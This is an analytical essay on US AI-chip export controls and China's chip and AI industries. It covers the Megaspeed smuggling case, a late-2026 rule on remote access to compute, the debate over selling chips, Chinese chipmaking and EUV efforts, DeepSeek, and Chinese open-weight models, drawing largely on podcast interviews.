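The smuggling that Schneider had described in 2024 became a national scandal in November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Hawkins explained the case on 12 November in the Odd Lots episode *What Nvidia's Megaspeed Scandal Is Really All About*. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Megaspeed Scandal and What It Means for Chip Export Controls* (2026), which summarises the episode, roughly 50,000 chips are unaccounted for across Megaspeed's data centres. Most are Blackwells, the generation after the H200. US intelligence has connected the company to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of smuggling.

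Hawkins also described how diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden users through intermediaries, usually works. A server maker sells to a distributor, and someone along the chain falsely declares where the servers are going. The Justice Department has taken over the Megaspeed investigation from BIS.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned at his board's request that month after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence allegedly regards her as a Chinese asset, though Trump's technology advisers Elon Musk and David Sacks have questioned this. The board reinstated him on 23 November, saying senior US officials had given it confidence that his return "poses no national security risk" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*).

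On the same day, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but made no finding that any had taken place. According to press accounts summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it.

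Megaspeed probably accounts for a small part of the restricted chips that have reached China. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. A Blackwell GPU needs under 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 50,000 of them would draw only about 0.1 gigawatts. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, also thinks other intermediaries are involved. She discussed a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures with Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. The SemiAnalysis figure is one firm's estimate of a trade that its participants hide, but even half of it would mean that large numbers of chips had reached China despite the ban on sales.

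### The rule on remote access

In mid-November BIS issued a rule closing the gap that the 2024 guests had discussed. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS.

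The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H200 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s.

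Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which fits Xu's point that the system matters more than the chip. Together, Chinese customers can still rent a few hundred GPUs from such a group, but not the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

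Much will depend on proof of what exporters knew. A false declaration of the kind Hawkins described is meant to keep an honest supplier from knowing the truth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* likewise describes the rule as an attempt to close some of the gaps, with enforcement still in doubt.

### Tighten the controls, or sell?

The argument for tighter controls has become more urgent because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. According to Rhodium Group, the AI company Anthropic and many hawks argue that if AI can soon build its own successors, whoever gets there first may gain a decisive lead, and the United States has only a short time in which its advantage in compute can decide the outcome. They add that such systems may be dangerous enough to call for slower development, which America can risk only if China slows down too. Scissors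 and Wong (2026) argue more simply in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China.

Miller also supports the controls. In The Long Game's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), released on 3 December, he said the dispute over AI chips is about much more than market share, because the chips will do a lot to determine how powerful countries become. He argued that without the controls China would now be the second-largest maker of leading-edge chips, behind Taiwan but far ahead of South Korea and the United States. He was speaking to a sympathetic host, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when the October 2022 rules came out. His argument also mainly supports the limits on chipmaking equipment. Those limits may have worked even if finished GPUs were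 smuggled past the sales ban, because an EUV machine is much harder to smuggle than a box of servers.

Huang and others who want to sell chips to China regard AI that improves itself as ordinary technical progress, with no point at which a lead becomes permanent. On that view, the United States gains more by keeping Chinese developers on American chips, and tighter controls mainly push them towards Chinese suppliers. Mueller adds that controls on compute can work only if they spread to more and more of the digital economy. So far the rules have spread as he describes, from machines and a few companies to who may rent a computer in Malaysia.

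The argument for selling GPUs to China may be strongest when applied to renting them. An American cloud company can monitor how a Chinese customer uses its GPUs and cut off access in a crisis, which a seller can't do after a sale. Dependence on rented GPUs would give Washington some real influence, at least until China had enough chips of its own.

On 30 November, Odd Lots also hosted Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the research firm Gavekal, who argued that the controls had backfired. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia and Apple face a new risk* (2026), his evidence was that China's trade surplus had risen from $250 billion to $1.3 trillion and that China had become the top car exporter. This is weak evidence about chips, because cars mostly need older ones, which the controls largely don't restrict, and a trade surplus depends on much else, including how little Chinese households spend.

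Rhodium Group has tried to quantify the choice by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump strikes a deal that sends Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces the limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the American lead as a multiple of Chinese compute.

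| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American clouds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead, but the two sides disagree about whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If strict controls were the reason China's output grew fast, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. The United States would have given up the revenue for several years of a much larger lead, but no lasting gain. Whether those years are worth the lost revenue depends on how soon AI can build its own successors.

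Neither policy can work while smuggling continues, because a Chinese company with smuggled Blackwells has less need to rent chips from an American company. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two. Selling older chips has lost political support for now. Huang testified before Congress in early December, and Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that the 11-hour hearing had left that policy politically dead, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Credit Spreads, China Chip Policy, and Buffett's Legacy* (2026).

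## Can China make its own advanced chips and AI?

Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 depend about as much on the growth of Chinese chip production as on American policy. Since January 2021, Odd Lots guests have been estimating how fast that production could grow. They have generally been more pessimistic about China's chips than about its AI models. A Chinese company can train a strong model on chips it has imported, smuggled or rented, but to make the chips itself it needs Chinese fabs and, eventually, Chinese chipmaking machines.

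### Five years behind in 2021

Dan Wang, then an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, discussed the state of the industry in *Dan Wang on China's Mission to Be a World Leader in Semiconductors*. That same winter, he told The Wire China that Chinese firms had worked out the basics of most parts of chipmaking but led in none of them. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was about five years behind TSMC by a generous estimate. Chip design was better, thanks largely to Huawei's chip designer, HiSilicon. The worst gaps were in machines and design software, which came mostly from American companies. China had failed to catch up even when it could buy the best tools.

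Wang was more hopeful about the long run, partly because he thought demand for leading-edge chips was weakening. The iPhone was the main source of that demand, and the world smartphone market had been shrinking for four years. Many newer uses, such as traffic lights, would need only older kinds of chip, which China could mostly make already. The AI boom has since undercut the first part of this argument. Wang had expected TSMC to slow down, which would have made it easier for SMIC to catch up, but demand for GPUs has given TSMC a strong reason to keep advancing.

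His argument about customers has held up better. Beijing had long relied on ministries and state-owned companies to buy inferior Chinese technology, hoping a world-class brand would emerge. That worked for high-speed rail but not for chips or aircraft, and private companies such as Alibaba kept buying American technology. Then the Trump administration sanctioned or threatened most of China's leading technology companies, and they started looking for suppliers that Washington could not cut off.

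On the 2021 podcast *Assessing Chinese Industrial Policy and the Impact of U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, Wang compared Huawei to NASA in the 1960s, which bought early chips for their performance regardless of cost. Small Chinese suppliers that Huawei would once have ignored now had a rich and demanding customer. He said the United States had responded to the Soviet Union and Japan by investing in itself, but was responding to China by "kneecapping Chinese firms". In his view, this was giving China a Sputnik moment, a shock like the one the first Soviet satellite gave Americans in 1957.

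He expected China's chipmaking to improve slowly and steadily, as its work on the iPhone had. China's share of the value of an iPhone rose from about 2% in 2008, almost all of it for assembly, to about 25% ten years later, as Chinese firms learned to make speakers and other simpler parts.

### Why chipmaking machines are hard to copy

In October 2022, Weisenthal suggested to Miller that the new controls would hurt China in the short term but speed up work on its own chip industry. He had doubts even as he said it, because he remembered from Miller's earlier visit that ASML depends on a supplier of extraordinarily smooth material for its mirrors, and because Intel was struggling to catch up with TSMC even though it faced no sanctions.

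Miller told Odd Lots that China could catch up with enough time and money, but it would need so much of both that Beijing might decide against it. The few companies that make the key machines have mostly held their positions for decades. A fab needs machines that move materials with almost atomic precision, run nearly without a break and cost no more than competing machines, so performing a process correctly a hundred times isn't enough.

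Toolmakers reach that standard by working closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, whose engineers use the machines in mass production and help adapt them. A Chinese toolmaker has to learn from fabs with lower volumes and older processes. Miller described this as a closed loop in which everything is "second or third best". The October rules made the loop harder to escape by restricting the parts that Chinese toolmakers could import.

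Wang and Miller both described how suppliers learn from their customers. Wang expected sanctions to give Chinese suppliers better customers than before, while Miller thought those customers would still be worse than ASML's. If both are right, China's toolmakers would improve faster than they used to but still not catch up.

### Do the controls backfire?

The hosts have returned to Weisenthal's objection several times. The argument is that as long as Chinese companies can buy the best foreign chips and machines, they have little reason to buy worse ones at home, so domestic suppliers make few sales and learn little. A ban forces Chinese companies to buy domestic products and put up with the faults until the suppliers fix them. By this reasoning, China eventually has an industry that Washington cannot cut off, and American companies have lost the sales that paid for their research.

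Events in late 2023 seemed to support this. Huawei had released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. The description of Odd Lots' *China Made a Chip Breakthrough That Shocked the World* mentions "the policies that are accelerating these gains". The guests were O'Loughlin, who had discussed Apple's chips on the show in 2020, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. They had already discussed the phone in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, which covered how advanced packaging and other uncontrolled technologies could make the ban on EUV machines less of an obstacle. That episode also covered the help that foreign equipment and software companies had given, which made the phone partly evidence of what China could still buy.

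Like Intel before it, SMIC had to print its finest patterns in several passes, which lowers the yield. Defects are a bigger problem for AI chips because those chips are larger. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of *d* per square centimetre, a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres has none with probability e^(−*dA*). If *d* is 0.2, about 82% of phone processors of 1 square centimetre have no defects, compared with only 20% of GPUs of 8 square centimetres. Manufacturers can salvage some defective GPUs by switching off the bad parts, but a foundry that can supply a popular phone may still struggle to supply data centres.

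In the summer of 2024, one of the Odd Lots hosts asked Schneider and Xu how much they believed that export controls speed up China's progress. Xu called it "a moving target". He said China should logically put all its resources into building the best GPU it could, but it was having great difficulty both designing good GPUs and making them in bulk, because American allies had joined the controls and Chinese firms had lost access to TSMC. He expected the gap to widen when Nvidia began mass-producing its Blackwell chips, which he said had roughly 30 times the performance of the chips OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

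Schneider was less sure. He said only about 10% of Blackwell's improvement came from a newer process node. Most came from faster memory and better connections between chips, which governments find harder to control than a single Dutch product, the EUV machine. He thought copying that machine was next to impossible, but considered it an open question whether Blackwell's other innovations would be as hard to copy. If they are easier, China could make considerable progress with the fabs it has.

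Alloway raised the objection again in May 2025, in the Odd Lots episode *Why the World Keeps Getting Shocked by China's Technological Progress*. She was talking to Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the China podcast *Sinica* and used to work for the Chinese internet company Baidu. Alloway mentioned an analogy she had heard other people draw with Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which humanity reorganises itself in response to an alien threat and technology flourishes for a while. Kuo agreed that something similar had happened. He said China had been content to hop along well behind the United States in advanced chips, but "we've basically compelled the frog to leap again". He thought China might now overtake the United States, as it had in 5G, solar power and electric cars.

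The Chinese state was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls, though. Schneider had told the show that over about ten years Beijing put two or three times as much into chips as the roughly $75 billion he expected the CHIPS Act to cost, and that Xi had foreseen export restrictions long before they came. The sanctions mainly changed what private companies were willing to buy, as Wang had said. Kuo's comparison with solar panels and electric cars is also too favorable to China, because neither depends on a machine that only one foreign company can make.

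The argument also assumes that American firms would otherwise have kept their Chinese customers. Robert Atkinson, who runs ITIF and opposed the broad controls, told Wang that Trump officials had answered that China would take over the market within ten years anyway, so American companies might as well take their losses now.

The controls have probably led Chinese companies to put more effort into domestic chips. It is much less clear that they have improved the results, since they also took away the machines and foreign partners that would have helped. Miller thinks the controls have held China back, while Kuo thinks they spurred it on. Both views are hard to disprove because they depend on how China would have done without the controls.

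### How Beijing steers money

After Schneider and Xu left, Alloway recalled her time in Hong Kong, when Beijing cracked down on internet companies such as Alibaba. She said policymakers had been very open about wanting less "disorderly" capital in consumer technology and more in hardware, especially chips, and that it was like "flipping a switch". Wang had returned to Odd Lots in October 2022 for *Dan Wang On the Extraordinary Moment for China's Party Congress*, which covered the grim mood at the internet giants, among other subjects.

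Weisenthal asked how a leader's wish becomes a decision by a student or a company. Kuo said it happens through key performance indicators (KPIs), the targets by which an organisation judges its staff. Xi's speeches contain few details, but local officials understand that their promotion depends on results. If Beijing wants data centres, every city tries to build one. Investors read the five-year plans to see where subsidies will go and regulations will loosen, and parents push their children towards engineering. Alloway added that Chinese banks relax their lending standards for favoured industries. She thought this clarity was the main difference from the United States, where a company that wants government support for a chip project still faces a lot of paperwork and uncertainty.

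Clear instructions can also lead governments to waste a great deal of money. In 2024, Alloway asked whether a command economy puts too much capital into whatever the government favours. Xu said the government had wasted money on chip manufacturing years before AI became important. This is a predictable risk of the system Kuo described, because an official can meet a target for building fabs long before anyone knows whether the fabs will produce good chips.

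China's serious AI models came from companies with private backing rather than from state projects. Schneider said that when his ChinaTalk team looked closely at government-sponsored models and data sets, there was often little behind them, and the team could not find a much-publicised chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought. State projects could not pay for the best engineers. Companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot had raised money from private venture capitalists and from large firms such as Alibaba, which made half of one investment in credits for renting its own GPUs. Schneider put these companies' models perhaps six months behind the American leaders.

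Xu explained that AI models were one of the few areas where Chinese venture capitalists could still hope for a normal return, because the crackdown had hurt so many others. Beijing had wanted to move money from apps into hardware. Some of it went into AI models instead, which may have been one of the policy's more useful results.

### Doing more with less compute

One of the hosts reminded Schneider of an idea he had discussed before, that a shortage of compute might make Chinese AI very efficient. He agreed that engineers who are short of something "will find a way" if there is money to be made. Six months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided a famous example when it released a model that performed close to the best American ones. US technology shares fell sharply, and Odd Lots interviewed the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz that month about the model and the sell-off.

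DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the underlying model used about $5.6 million of GPU time, excluding earlier research and experiments. It trained the model on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rules, and its engineers reorganised the training to work around the slower connections. This supports Schneider's point about efficiency, but DeepSeek used American chips, so its success wasn't evidence that China could make its own.

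Efficiency gains also do less to close a gap when rivals can copy them. Suppose an American company has ten times as many GPUs as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company learns to get three times as much from each. Its disadvantage falls to about three to one. If it then publishes the method, as DeepSeek did with much of its work, the American company can use it too, and the ratio returns to ten to one. The Chinese company still has a much better model than before, which may be good enough to sell.

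Alloway told Kuo that people had treated DeepSeek as if it came out of nowhere, although it had been publishing papers for months. She also repeated the story that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, moved into AI after Xi complained about talent going to waste in finance. Kuo found this plausible but did not know the details. He thought outsiders were surprised so often because many Americans believe that freedom alone guarantees a lead in innovation, and because they admire lone inventors and pay less attention to how quickly China spreads and scales up a technology. (Alloway had her own measure of that progress. A dreadful toilet in the Chinese countryside in the early 2000s had given way, by 2019, to one of the nicest bathrooms she had ever seen, in a Beijing shopping mall.)

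When she asked whether authoritarian rule helps or harms technology, Kuo said the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out, though he suspected that limits on free inquiry would hurt China in the end. Xu had said that AI developers have less high-quality Chinese text for training because censors delete so much from the Chinese internet and users write in so many coded phrases to avoid them. Schneider did not think this mattered much. He said that only 0.2% of GPT-4's training data was in Mandarin, yet the model was almost as capable in Chinese as in English, and that Chinese laboratories were happy to train mostly on English.

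### Huawei and SMIC against Nvidia

Huawei is the company most likely to replace Nvidia in China. In June 2025, Eva Dou, a Washington Post journalist who wrote a history of Huawei, discussed with Odd Lots how the company started in Shenzhen, one of the first places where China allowed private enterprise, and grew into a possible rival to Nvidia. In late 2020, Wang had found Huawei desperate, running out of phones to sell and turning to car technology. Its recovery since then is some evidence for his view that sanctions would force it to build up Chinese suppliers.

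China's AI chips are still far behind. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* put Nvidia's best chip at about four times the performance of China's best, and forecast that no Chinese chip would match Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, until the last quarter of 2027. It forecast that Nvidia's newest chip would by then have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. If that is even roughly accurate, Xu was right that the gap would widen.

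How many chips China can make is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. If each chip missing from Megaspeed's data centres is worth four of Huawei's, as ChinaTalk's ratio implies, the roughly 50,000 missing chips would provide about as much compute as those 200,000. ChinaTalk also said that TSMC, rather than SMIC, might have made many of Huawei's existing chips. That would embarrass the officials who enforce the controls, but it would also mean that SMIC was having more trouble than it seemed.

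China could partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. In 2024, one of the hosts asked whether China's ability to build power stations quickly would give it an advantage. Schneider thought this "might be a bit of a red herring", though he could imagine China building data centres twice as large and twice as expensive, with extra coal and nuclear plants to run them. Doubling their size would fall far short of closing a 26-fold gap, and SMIC would have to make all the additional chips.

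More Chinese companies now want their own chips. According to the description of Odd Lots' *Grace Shao on What the World Should Know About Chinese AI*, recorded in Hong Kong in 2026, companies such as Baidu are trying to supply their own chips, models and cloud services. But they still need someone to manufacture the chips they design, and as long as TSMC can't make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, Baidu has to compete with Huawei for capacity at the same few fabs. Shao, an independent researcher, interviewed the technology analyst Paul Triolo for her newsletter, AI Proem. They discussed this competition for domestic capacity and whether Huawei's software, CANN, could draw developers away from Nvidia's CUDA, which most of them already use to program GPUs.

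SMIC's long-term prospects depend on whether China can build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

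The prototype makes "next to impossible" look too strong, but it has not yet run accurately and cheaply in a fab day after day, which was the test Miller described in 2022. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chips made with the technology reached shops in 2019. China may need less time, since it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. Even so, it is unlikely to produce many chips this way before the 2030s.

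### Chinese models at the end of 2026

Chinese AI models have done much better than Chinese chips. In 2024, Schneider described an online debate in China about how much its developers depended on the American company Meta. Meta was releasing its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download, run and adapt them. He thought Chinese developers might be in trouble if Meta stopped doing this before they had improved their own methods and hardware.

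By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Moonshot, one of the start-ups that Schneider and Xu had named, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) shows that on 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi was still some months behind the best American models, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not let anyone download.

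That is close to the six months Schneider estimated in 2024, so Chinese developers have roughly kept pace for over two years while Nvidia moved further ahead of Huawei. Efficient methods explain some of this, and so do imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, but nobody can tell from a model's score how much each contributed. If Washington enforces the November rule on remote access, Chinese developers will have to rely more on Huawei and SMIC, and the gap between the two countries' models may start to follow the gap between their chips.
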